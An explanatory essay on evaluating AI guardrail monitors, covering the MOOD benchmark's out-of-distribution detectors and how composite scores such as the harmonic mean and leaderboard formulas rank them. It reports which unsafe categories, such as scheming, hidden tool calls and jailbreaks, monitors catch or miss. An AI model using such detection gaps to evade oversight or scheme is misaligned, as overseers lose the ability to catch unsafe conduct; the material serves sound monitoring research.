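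#### Two ways to measure unfamiliarity

Feng and colleagues tested guardrail models alone and in combination with OOD detectors. One of the detectors uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a conversation the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, the standard formula is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

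A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The detector's language model was trained only on safe conversations, so unusual conversations tend to have higher perplexity. Perplexity works well for detecting sycophancy, because flattering words appear throughout the response, but badly for detecting deceptive tool use, because a few odd tokens have little effect on the average.

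The other detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud of data, taking account of the cloud's shape. The points in this case are the guardrail model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. For activations h, and a cloud of safe conversations with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

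The matrix Σ describes how much the safe conversations vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in an uncorrelated direction, a move of 10 units is one standard deviation in the first direction and ten in the second. A conversation can therefore get a high score by differing from the safe conversations in a direction where they vary little. The detector worked best on activations from the last token of the conversation, where the guardrail model also makes its safe/unsafe decision.

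#### Adding scores and adding metrics

Feng and colleagues combined a guardrail model with a detector by adding their scores for each conversation:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x).

When both detectors were used, S_OOD was the average of their normalised scores. λ was set, without using OOD data, to the largest value that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% limit.

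Adding the scores of several monitors creates a new monitor that flags different conversations, whereas a composite metric, which also involves a weighted sum, only summarises monitors that already exist. A monitor built by adding scores can have a higher recall than either of its parts, while an average of two recalls always lies between them. The software package for the benchmark, *MOOD Bench*, combines monitors by taking the minimum, mean or λ-weighted sum of their scores for each conversation.

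For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the combined threshold is 8. A conversation with a guard score of 0.5 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 has a combined score of 6.5 and passes. A more unusual conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 90 scores 9.5, so the monitor flags it. But the monitor also flags a harmless conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 130, because it scores 10, even though the guardrail model rated it very likely to be safe.

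#### Results on unsafe conversations

The table shows recall in percent for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last row, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the familiar set.

| Test set | Guard alone | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
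| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average (all eight) | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Adding both detectors raised the published average by about 7 points without reducing recall on familiar harm. Almost all of the gain came from failures that the guardrail model already caught fairly often, and jailbreaks contributed the most. The detectors made little difference on the two kinds of deceptive tool use and on insecure code, where the guardrail model had caught almost nothing. Feng and colleagues, who analysed a larger model, emphasise that Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on such sets, but those gains were less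 than 4 points in absolute terms.

Adding detectors was also a low-compute alternative to using a bigger model. With both detectors, a monitor built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guardrail model built on the 32-billion-parameter version. Combining five guardrail models and taking the highest score didn't help, because their outputs were nearly identical.

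More varied training data improved recall on some failures. For each failure, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 guardrail model on the original data plus the test sets for the other six failures. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code. Some of the improvement may be due to similarities between the test sets, such as the two kinds of deceptive tool use.

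The best combination depended on the permitted false-positive rate and the size of the base model. Adding perplexity alone gave the highest average recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate (36.0%), and adding Mahalanobis distance alone gave the highest at 2% (56.3%). Using both detectors was best for the four smaller base models, while Mahalanobis distance alone was best for the two largest.

### Harmless content that is unfamiliar

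MOOD includes one test of harmless but unfamiliar content, which uses safe conversations translated into Swahili, such as a knock-knock joke about a banana and an orange. The thresholds didn't change, so each monitor still flagged about 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The guardrail model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. With perplexity it flagged 10.9%, with Mahalanobis distance 98.4%, and with both detectors 97.8%. The monitor with the highest recall on unforeseen failures would therefore block almost every harmless conversation in Swahili. Feng and colleagues expected some false positives, since a detector that responds to unfamiliar harmful content will also respond to unfamiliar harmless content. The way they chose λ probably made the problem worse, because it gave the detector as much weight as possible, subject only to a check on familiar data.

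Even a small amount of unfamiliar traffic would cause many more false alarms. If 5% of a chatbot's safe conversations were in Swahili, the monitor with both detectors would flag 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 97.8% = 5.8% of all safe conversations, compared with about 1% for the guardrail model alone. More than four-fifths of the false alarms from the monitor with both detectors would come from the Swahili conversations.

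The zero for the guardrail model alone isn't evidence that it understands Swahili. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, and a model that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same result. The low agreement with Swahili labels in *Lost in Refusal* is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although it concerns a different model. A full test would need all four combinations of content:

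| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Recall, used as U | False-positive rate, fixed at 1% in MOOD |
| Unfamiliar | Recall on unforeseen failures, used as O | False-positive rate, measured in MOOD only for Swahili |

A composite of U and O uses only the "unsafe" column. MOOD's threshold rule accounts for familiar safe content, so the composite lacks only a term for unfamiliar safe content.

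Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove such false positives once they confirm that the content is harmless. They added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The false-positive rate of the detector combined with the guardrail model then fell from 98.4% to 7.6% on Swahili, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

But it doesn't show how the monitor treats harmless content that nobody has anticipated. The change makes Swahili familiar to the detector, but the next new language or format might cause as many false alarms until someone notices and adds examples. That may be acceptable if the monitor sends conversations to human reviewers, but much less so if it blocks them automatically. Swahili is also an extreme case, since nearly every word differs from the English training data. A new topic in English might cause far fewer false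 alarms, but MOOD doesn't test that.

### How the missing term changes a composite

The table below ranks eight of the monitors by two composites. The first is the average of familiar recall and the published average recall. The second is the harmonic mean of those two recall figures and specificity on Swahili, calculated as three divided by the sum of the three reciprocals. Feng and colleagues don't report these composites, so all of them are calculated from the published figures.

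Three of the monitors use an instruction-tuned model, a general-purpose model trained to follow instructions. The model rates how well a conversation complies with a set of written rules (the alignment score), how uncertain that rating is (the uncertainty score), or both.

| Monitor | Familiar recall | Average recall | Swahili specificity | Mean of two recalls | Harmonic mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
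| Guard + both detectors | 91.1% | 45.7% | 2.2% | 0.684 | 0.062 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 44.8% | 1.6% | 0.681 | 0.046 |
| Guard + perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 89.1% | 0.671 | 0.661 |
| Guard + instruction-tuned uncertainty | 91.2% | 41.2% | 98.9% | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 100% | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Five guards combined | 90.3% | 37.1% | 100% | 0.637 | 0.625 |
| Instruction-tuned alignment + uncertainty | 53.2% | 19.8% | 97.8% | 0.365 | 0.377 |
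| Instruction-tuned alignment | 50.1% | 18.2% | 97.8% | 0.342 | 0.352 |

The monitor with both detectors ranks first by the mean of the two recalls. Including harmless Swahili conversations drops it to seventh, below two monitors that miss about half of the familiar harmful content. Guard plus instruction-tuned uncertainty then ranks first, scoring 0.662 to guard plus perplexity's 0.661.

That lead is too small to mean anything, and it depends on counting the familiar set twice, once as U and again in the published average. If the average covers only the seven unfamiliar sets, guard plus perplexity leads by 0.603 to 0.595. The fall of the two Mahalanobis monitors in the ranking is much more robust, since they remain last with either average.

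The version trained with 20 Swahili examples would rank first, at about 0.680, if its familiar recall stayed at 91.3% (Feng and colleagues give only its average). But it would rank first because it was trained on the language used in the test, so its specificity doesn't measure the same thing as the others'.

The benchmark's public ranking has a different winner even without the Swahili term. On the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, where all entries date from 18 May 2026, guard plus Mahalanobis is first with 46.7% and guard plus both detectors is second with 46.5%. In the paper's main results, guard plus Mahalanobis scores 44.8% and guard plus both detectors scores 45.7%. Most of the difference comes from the missing-tools set, where their recall is 17.4% and 6.6% respectively on the leaderboard, but 2.7% and 0.7% in the paper. An appendix to the paper gives different averages for the same 1% limit,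 43.1% and 44.8%. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, because the gap between them is smaller than the discrepancies between the published versions.

The leaderboard describes its overall score as the average across OOD domains, but the reported scores match the average only if the familiar set is included. Excluding that set would lower the top two scores to 40.3% and 40.1% without changing their order. The Swahili column is blank for every monitor, so the top entry's 98.4% false-positive rate on Swahili does not appear in the ranking.

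## Rules for combining two accuracies

The main rules for combining two accuracies into one score are the weighted arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean, the product and the minimum. They differ in how much a high accuracy on one type of content can make up for a low accuracy on the other.

Three hypothetical guardrail models, guards A, B and C, illustrate this. Each guard scores u on U and o on O. Both scores are recalls in this example, so u is the share of familiar unsafe items the guard catches and o is the share of unfamiliar unsafe items it catches. Guard A has u = 0.95 and o = 0.40, guard B has u = 0.75 and o = 0.62, and guard C has 0.66 on both.

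| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | (u + o) / 2 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.660 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, weight 0.7 on u | 0.7u + 0.3o | 0.785 | 0.711 | 0.660 | A |
| Geometric mean | √(u × o) | 0.616 | 0.682 | 0.660 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 2uo / (u + o) | 0.563 | 0.679 | 0.660 | B |
| Product | u × o | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.436 | B |
| Minimum | the smaller of u and o | 0.400 | 0.620 | 0.660 | C |

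The weighted arithmetic mean is w × u + (1 − w) × o, where w is the weight on u. When u and o are both recalls, this equals the overall recall on unsafe messages of which a share w is familiar. If 700 of 1,000 unsafe messages are familiar, A catches 665 of those and 120 of the other 300, or 785 in all.

The product is the chance that a model catches both a randomly chosen familiar item and a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is the square of the geometric mean, so the two always rank models in the same order. But its values look low, since a model that scores 0.9 on both parts has a product of 0.81.

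The three means and the minimum belong to one family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used it to combine the scores of general-purpose AI models in ten areas of ability. For two parts with equal weights, the formula is

M = ((uᵖ + oᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

This is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Fourati says p sets the degree of "compensability", meaning how far strengths can offset weaknesses. B beats C under all three means, and C overtakes B only when p falls to about −8, so the minimum is much stricter than the harmonic mean.

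### What an extra point is worth

The slope of a formula is how much the composite rises for each extra point of u or o. The last two columns give the slopes for guard A, with equal weights for the arithmetic mean.

| Rule | Slope in u | Slope in o | A: per point of u | A: per point of o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w | 1 − w | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | ½√(o/u) | ½√(u/o) | 0.32 | 0.77 |
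| Harmonic mean | 2o² / (u + o)² | 2u² / (u + o)² | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Product | o | u | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Minimum, if u > o | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For guard A, a developer maximising the harmonic mean would therefore gain over five times as much from an extra point of OOD accuracy as from an extra point of accuracy on unsafe content. The incentive to favour one accuracy over the other is weaker for B, where the slopes are 0.41 and 0.60, and disappears for C, where both are 0.50. If the score is the minimum of the two accuracies, C's developer gains nothing from improving only one of them.

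The ratio of the two slopes determines how much unsafe accuracy A must gain to offset a small loss of OOD accuracy. The required gain is equal to the loss under the arithmetic mean, u/o = 2.4 times the loss under the geometric mean or product, and (u/o)² = 5.6 times the loss under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no gain is enough. The harmonic mean can be almost as strict. If A's OOD accuracy fell from 40% to 39%, its unsafe accuracy would have to rise by 6.2 points to restore the harmonic mean, which is impossible because it is already at 95%.

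### When one part is zero

A guard that catches all familiar harm and no unfamiliar harm gets an arithmetic mean of 0.5, or 0.7 with a weight of 0.7 on u. The other four rules give it zero. (If both parts are zero, the harmonic formula divides zero by zero, and the evaluator has to define the result as zero.)

The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny differences in recall near zero, although it seems reasonable to give zero to a guard that catches nothing in one category. Feng and colleagues' guardrail model had a recall of 0.0% on insecure code, so the geometric mean of its eight recalls is zero. Catching one insecure conversation in a thousand, a difference no user would notice, would have raised the mean to 10.1%.

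Fourati replaces scores of zero with one millionth. In that analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean is only 16% and its harmonic mean rounds to zero, although its arithmetic mean is 58%. Replacing zeros with one thousandth instead would roughly double the geometric mean.

Fourati also considers the minimum too insensitive to be practical in many cases, since it changes only when the weakest part improves, and proposes averaging the score over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the three guards this gives 0.617, 0.682 and 0.660, almost the same as their geometric means. This avoids choosing a single p, but someone still has to choose the range, and extending it far enough below −1 would put C first.

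### How the weights change the winner

With the arithmetic mean, C scores 0.66 at every weight because its two parts are equal. B scores 0.62 + 0.13w and A scores 0.40 + 0.55w. B overtakes C at w = 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.31, and A overtakes B at w = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52. B therefore wins at equal weights, but an evaluator who raised the weight on familiar harm from 0.50 to 0.53 would choose A.

The other means can have weights too. The weighted geometric mean is uʷ × o¹⁻ʷ, and the weighted harmonic mean is 1 / (w/u + (1 − w)/o). Their crossovers are at different weights:

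| Mean | C wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | w below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.52 | above 0.52 |
| Geometric | w below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.65 | above 0.65 |
| Harmonic | w below 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.76 | above 0.76 |

With a weight of 0.7 on familiar harm, A therefore scores higher under the arithmetic and geometric means, but B scores higher under the harmonic mean. The weights and the type of mean have to be chosen together, because the same weight has a different effect in each formula.

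### The gap between the two accuracies

Another possible measure is the gap, u − o, where smaller is better. It is 0.55 for A, 0.13 for B and 0 for C. The gap is useful for diagnosis, since A's large gap suggests that much of its ability depends on familiar material. (It could also mean that the unfamiliar test set is harder for everyone.)

Subtracting one accuracy from the other is a bad way to rank models, because the difference doesn't show how high either accuracy is. A guard that catches 10% of familiar harm and 10% of unfamiliar harm has a gap of zero, the same as guard C. The ratio o/u has the same flaw, since it is 1 for both guards.

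Ranking by the gap can also move a model up when it gets worse. If a faulty update cut A's unsafe accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50, its gap would shrink from 0.55 to 0.10, and A would overtake B. If C's unsafe accuracy rose to 0.80 with no change in its OOD accuracy, its gap would grow to 0.14, and C would fall behind B.

Abdullahi and colleagues report that DynaGuard's F1 is 6.7 points lower in African languages than in English, while PolyGuard's is 2.6 points higher. Ranking the models by this gap puts PolyGuard first, although DynaGuard's F1 is higher in both conditions, by 24 points in English and 14 in the African languages.

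A developer who wants to discourage large gaps could subtract a multiple of the gap from the average:

score = (u + o) / 2 − λ × |u − o|.

If λ is ½, the score equals the minimum of the two accuracies. If λ is larger, the score falls whenever the higher accuracy improves, which is the same fault the gap itself has. The minimum therefore applies the largest penalty of this kind that never lowers the score when either accuracy improves.

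### The F-measure in information retrieval

The harmonic mean became popular in machine learning largely through research on search engines. In the 1970s, researchers had several ways of combining precision and recall into one number. Van Rijsbergen (1979) called many of them "rather ad hoc" in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, and gave the sum of precision and recall as the simplest example.

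Van Rijsbergen wanted to derive a measure from explicit assumptions about how users compare pairs of precision and recall. One assumption is that the comparisons are transitive, so if a user considers the first pair at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, the user also considers the first at least as good as the third. Another is that if one precision value is better than another at some level of recall, it is better at every level. If six such conditions hold, a theorem in measurement theory guarantees that some function of precision plus some function of recall ranks the pairs in the user's order of preference.

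The theorem doesn't say which functions to use. For that, van Rijsbergen assumed "decreasing marginal effectiveness": a user might give up one point of precision for one point of recall, but would not make the same trade again. Reciprocals fit this assumption, and lead to the measure

E = 1 − 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R),

where P is precision, R is recall and α is the weight on precision. The F-measure is 1 − E, a weighted harmonic mean, and F1 is the version with α = ½. The name seems to be a mistake. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, pass on a recollection that it came from a 1992 evaluation of text-extraction systems, whose organisers had confused the measure with a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book.

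Van Rijsbergen noted that the same analysis could work for other pairs of quantities and for more than two. Applied to u and o, the formula is

F = (1 + β²) × u × o / (β² × u + o),

where β is supposed to be how many times as important o is as u. This description is easy to misread. With β = 2, the weights are 0.2 on u and 0.8 on o, so when the two accuracies are equal, an extra point of o is worth four times as much as an extra point of u. The two become equally valuable only when o is twice u. (The original chapter prints this ratio the wrong way round.) An evaluator who wants a two-to-one weighting should set β² to 2, not β.

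The derivation also does not single out the harmonic mean. Christen and colleagues point out that logarithms satisfy the assumption of decreasing marginal effectiveness as well as reciprocals do, and that using logarithms leads to the geometric mean. They conclude that the choice of the harmonic mean "seems arbitrary". Van Rijsbergen had acknowledged that the model did not produce a unique measure.

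The assumption may not hold for guardrail models. If every missed message does the same amount of harm, a weighted arithmetic mean is the natural choice. If attackers can discover which kinds of content a guard misses and send only those, the lower accuracy matters most, which favours the minimum. The harmonic mean is a compromise between these two measures, but neither case directly justifies it.

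### Seen and unseen classes in image recognition

Generalised zero-shot learning is a closer precedent, because it also combines accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar material. An image classifier trains on labelled pictures of some classes but has only descriptions of others, such as a list of an animal's attributes. The test includes pictures from both groups of classes and doesn't indicate which group each picture belongs to.

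*Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) compared 13 methods on five datasets and proposed combining accuracy on seen and unseen classes with the harmonic mean. It rejected the arithmetic mean because a much higher accuracy on seen classes would influence it too much. The paper's results for aPY, a small dataset with 32 classes, show the problem. The arithmetic means in this table are calculated from the published accuracies.

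| Method | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSE | 91.2% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 0.0% |
| CMT with novelty detection | 74.2% | 10.9% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| SYNC | 66.3% | 7.4% | 36.9% | 13.3% |

The arithmetic mean ranks CONSE first, although CONSE recognised none of the unseen classes. The harmonic mean ranks CMT with novelty detection first. The two means also give different top-ranked methods on two of the other four datasets.

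The gap's flaw also appears in the same results on SUN, a dataset of 717 scene types. The method SAE has the smallest gap (9.2 points) but also the lowest accuracy on seen classes (18.0%). Another method, ALE, beats it by 15 points on seen classes and 13 on unseen ones.

Researchers in a related field, open-set domain adaptation, adopted the harmonic mean after finding a fault in their older score. Their classifiers have to name objects from known classes and label everything else "unknown". The older score treated "unknown" as one more class and averaged accuracy over all the classes. *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the example of a system with perfect accuracy on ten known classes that never recognises an unknown object. The older score gives this system 10/11, or 90.9%, and would give it 99.0% with 100 known classes. The harmonic mean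 gives it zero. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) describes the harmonic mean as "commonly adopted".

The older score's main fault was arguably that its weights depended on the number of known classes rather than on a judgement of what mattered. Feng and colleagues report an average recall that is weighted the opposite way, with only one-eighth of the weight on familiar harm. At that weight, C would beat both A and B.

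### Objections to the harmonic mean

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object that the harmonic mean uses different weights for different systems. They studied software that finds records about the same person or thing in separate databases, and showed that the F-measure equals a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall whose weights depend on the software's own results. For u and o, the equivalent identity is

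2uo / (u + o) = [o / (u + o)] × u + [u / (u + o)] × o.

The weight on u is 0.30 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C. Hand and Christen argue that the weights should depend on the problem and the user, not on the system under evaluation. When both accuracies are recalls, the harmonic mean is a guard's overall recall on a stream of unsafe messages, but the share of familiar messages in that stream varies by guard, from 30% for A to 50% for C.

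This is a serious objection if the buyer knows roughly how much of the harmful traffic will be familiar, since every guard will face the same traffic and the buyer can use that share as w. But the share is often unknown. For this reason, *OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises overall accuracy in image classification, which the group with more test images can dominate. The harmonic mean's weights don't depend on the size of either test set, and they always favour the weaker part. A cautious buyer may want this, but anyone who uses the harmonic mean should state that this weighting is a preference.

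Some criticisms of F1 don't apply to a harmonic mean of u and o. Christen and colleagues object that F1 averages proportions of different things, since precision is a proportion of flagged items and recall is a proportion of positive items. Both u and o are proportions of unsafe items, so averaging them makes more sense. Their harmonic mean also doesn't change with prevalence, whereas F1 does.

Their advice never to report the F-measure without precision and recall does apply. In their example, two classifiers have the same F1 of 0.769, but one has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, while the other has 0.654 and 0.933. A guard with u = 0.95 and o = 0.53 would likewise have the same harmonic mean as B, but would miss a fifth as much familiar harm as B and about a quarter more unfamiliar harm.

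### Punishing imbalance only between the included parts

Advocates of the harmonic mean usually argue that it is safer because it penalizes imbalance. Xian and colleagues say it encourages good performance on both seen and unseen classes, and their results support this. However, it can penalize imbalance only between the accuracies included in the formula.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives an example from software that labels words by their part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems labelled it a noun every time. This gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 90% for nouns. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of those figures all fall between 90% and 100%, whatever the weights, as do the minimum and maximum. The system never recognises "water" as a verb, but neither recall nor precision for nouns measures that. Powers reports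 that developers commonly raised their F-scores by replacing a principled method with this kind of guess.

The precedents from image recognition avoid this problem because raising one of their two accuracies tends to lower the other. A classifier that labels every image with an unseen class gets zero on seen classes, so its harmonic mean is zero. The harmonic mean doesn't offer the same protection when it combines recall on unsafe content with recall on out-of-distribution content, since flagging more raises both.

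Even in zero-shot learning, the harmonic mean depends on how the developer balances the two groups. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) reports that adjusting one calibrating factor greatly raised an existing method's harmonic mean. It concludes that the harmonic mean without calibration "may be a misleading metric", because a low score can reflect a badly chosen setting rather than a poor classifier.

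Adjusting a guard's threshold can raise its composite score while making the guard worse. Suppose B's developer lowers its threshold, which raises u from 0.75 to 0.90 and o from 0.62 to 0.85, but cuts B's specificity on unfamiliar content (the share of unfamiliar safe messages it lets through) from 90% to 30%. The harmonic mean of u and o rises from 0.679 to 0.874. If that specificity is included as a third part, the harmonic mean falls from 0.739 to 0.534.

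The same is true of the real monitors in the MOOD results. Replacing the arithmetic mean of familiar recall and average recall with their harmonic mean doesn't change the order of the eight monitors compared earlier. The monitor with both detectors still ranks first, at 0.609, despite its false alarms on Swahili.

A composite can also miss errors that depend on how two steps work together. Hua and colleagues studied classifiers that first decide whether an image belongs to a familiar or new group, and then choose a class within that group. They proved that for any such classifier, a worse one has the same harmonic mean of accuracy on familiar and new classes, because that score is calculated as if the first step were correct.

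Adding a score for the first step doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a guard has two steps, one that detects unfamiliar messages and another that labels them safe or unsafe, and each step is right on one of two messages. The guard handles one message correctly if both steps are right on the same message, and neither if they are right on different messages. Each step is 50% accurate in both cases, so any formula that uses only those two accuracies gives both cases the same score.

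Hua and colleagues propose a measure that checks the steps together. The score is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one new image, in which the detector ranks the two images correctly and the classifier labels both correctly. A guardrail evaluator who includes both novelty detection and correct labelling in O would need a similar joint check, because averaging two separate scores doesn't show whether both steps succeed on the same messages.

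## How published leaderboards compute a headline score

No known public leaderboard combines exactly U, the accuracy on familiar unsafe content, and O, the accuracy on unfamiliar content. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* comes closest, with a plain average of recall across unsafe test sets and a separate column for the familiar ones. Other leaderboards average scores on test sets that their publishers chose for other reasons. The weight of unfamiliar content in those scores, if any, depends on easily overlooked details of the formula.

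### GuardRate

HiveTrace publishes a leaderboard called GuardRate, which calculates its headline score in three steps:

1. The dataset score is the harmonic mean of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR. FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of unsafe items that the model misses. The two parts are therefore specificity and recall.
2. The group score is the harmonic mean of the dataset scores in a group. A group is a family of related datasets, such as jailbreak tests.
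3. The final score is the geometric mean of the group scores.

A guardrail model with an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.20 on one dataset has a dataset score of 2 × 0.95 × 0.80 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.869. If the only other dataset in the group scores 0.70, the group score is 0.775. If the only other group scores 0.90, the final score is √(0.775 × 0.90) = 0.835.

The dataset score avoids two of F1's problems. It doesn't change with prevalence, and a classifier that labels everything unsafe scores zero because its specificity is zero.

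GuardRate also plots each model's average FPR against its average FNR, using arithmetic means. Models at the same point on this chart can have different scores. Suppose two models never flag safe content. One misses 30% of unsafe items on each of a group's two datasets, and the other misses 10% on one and 50% on the other. Both have an average FNR of 30%, but their group scores are 0.824 and 0.783.

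#### Grouping as a hidden weight

GuardRate's formula has no explicit weights, but HiveTrace implicitly weights datasets by sorting them into groups. Each group counts equally in the final geometric mean, so a group of ten jailbreak datasets counts as much as a group with a single Swahili dataset.

Suppose guard D has a dataset score of 0.90 on three sets of familiar content and 0.50 on one set of unfamiliar content. Guard E has 0.78 on each of the familiar sets and 0.60 on the unfamiliar one. Their final scores depend on the grouping:

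| Grouping | D | E | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets in one group | 0.750 | 0.726 | D |
| Two familiar sets in one group, the third with the unfamiliar set | 0.761 | 0.727 | D |
| Each dataset in its own group | 0.777 | 0.730 | D |
| Three familiar sets in one group, the unfamiliar set alone | 0.671 | 0.684 | E |

E ranks first only when the unfamiliar set is in its own group and so gets half the weight. The other three groupings give it a quarter, and their scores differ only because a harmonic mean is more sensitive to a low score than a geometric mean. An evaluator who wanted O to count for half of a GuardRate-style score could therefore put all familiar datasets in one group and all unfamiliar ones in another.

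#### Missing classes and zero scores

The dataset formula needs both safe and unsafe items. HiveTrace reports FNR and recall for datasets with only unsafe items, and FPR and specificity for datasets with only safe items, but it doesn't define a dataset score for either case. Treating the missing FPR as zero would give a constant "unsafe" classifier a perfect score on every all-unsafe dataset. A safer solution is to pair an all-unsafe set with an all-safe one and take one error rate from each. GuardRate does this with its "combined" dataset type, which has a harmful part and a safe part.

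HiveTrace also attaches the condition "S_group > 0" to the final step, presumably because the calculation uses logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the condition means that groups with a score of zero drop out of the average, a model can raise its final score by scoring zero on a group. A model with group scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a final score of 0.416. If the last score fell to zero and dropped out, the final score would rise to 0.849. A model can get a zero for a whole group just by flagging every safe item in one dataset, because a single zero makes the harmonic mean zero.

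HiveTrace warns that GuardRate doesn't publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may not be statistically significant. For example, on a dataset with 200 unsafe items, such as XSTest, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. With specificity fixed at 95%, the dataset score could range from 0.835 to 0.900.

*Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models that accept several kinds of media, also uses a geometric mean. Its balanced score combines safety, utility and reliability, each on a 100-point scale. Reliability is based on the false-positive rate on benign inputs, so over-blocking lowers the headline score. For example, a model with 90 for safety, 80 for utility and 10 for reliability would have a balanced score of 41.6, compared with an arithmetic mean of 60. This is close to the three-part composite that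 the MOOD results support, except that the third part would have to come from unfamiliar safe content, not from benign content in general.

### CircleGuardBench and the price of speed

*CircleGuardBench*, from the company White Circle, includes speed in its headline score. White Circle multiplies a guardrail model's F1 scores together and adjusts the product for moderation errors during the test and for running time. It normalises running time so that the fastest model gets 0 and the slowest acceptable one gets 1. A model with perfect accuracy that reaches or exceeds the time limit gets a headline score of 0.7.

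The simplest formula that fits this description is

score = (F1₁ × … × F1ₖ) × (1 − e) × (1 − 0.3n),

where k is the number of F1 scores and e is the error ratio. The calculations below use this formula and assume that e is zero.

A product shrinks quickly as the number of parts grows, even if every part is good. White Circle says that a fast model with an accuracy of 0.95 can beat a slower model with perfect accuracy. Whether it does depends on how many F1 scores are in the product:

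| Number of F1 scores | Product if all are 0.90 | Product if all are 0.95 | A perfect model loses to the fastest 0.95 model if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | n is above 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.857 | n is above 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.774 | n is above 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.698 | never |

Adding another accuracy test therefore makes speed less important, although the 0.7 cap stays the same. Being as slow as the limit allows lowers a model's score as much as a fall in F1 from 0.90 to 0.63 when there is one test, but only as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.84 on each test when there are five. Taking the geometric mean of the F1 scores before adjusting for time would fix this. It would also keep scores comparable when the publisher adds a test. With the product, a model with an F1 of 0.90 on every test would drop from 0.590 to 0.531, before the time adjustment, when a sixth test is added.

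Artificial Analysis, by contrast, measures latency on a fixed subset of 450 prompts but leaves it out of the headline score, arguing that latency and cost usually break ties between models that are already accurate enough. This seems better for most buyers, because a product with a strict time limit can't use a model that exceeds it, however accurate, and saving a few milliseconds may not help much when there is no such limit.

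CircleGuardBench has something like an out-of-distribution part. It covers 17 categories of harm, and for each harmful question White Circle created jailbreaks with a system that repeatedly rewrites a request until a language model gives a harmful answer. These attacks may be unlike anything in a guardrail model's training data, though White Circle doesn't check this for each model.

White Circle removed responses on which three language models disagreed, which makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes many borderline cases. It also released the leaderboard together with two of its own models, which it says outperform ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics. Because the company designed the attacks, chose how heavily to weight speed and competed in the ranking, the individual F1 scores and running times deserve more attention than the combined score.

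### Equal weight for datasets or for items

Even a simple average requires a choice of what to average. *RePolicy* computes its overall score as the unweighted mean of F1 on six sets of agent transcripts, which contain between 289 and 2,653 items each. Each set counts for one-sixth of the score, so the largest, AgentHazard, has no more weight than the others.

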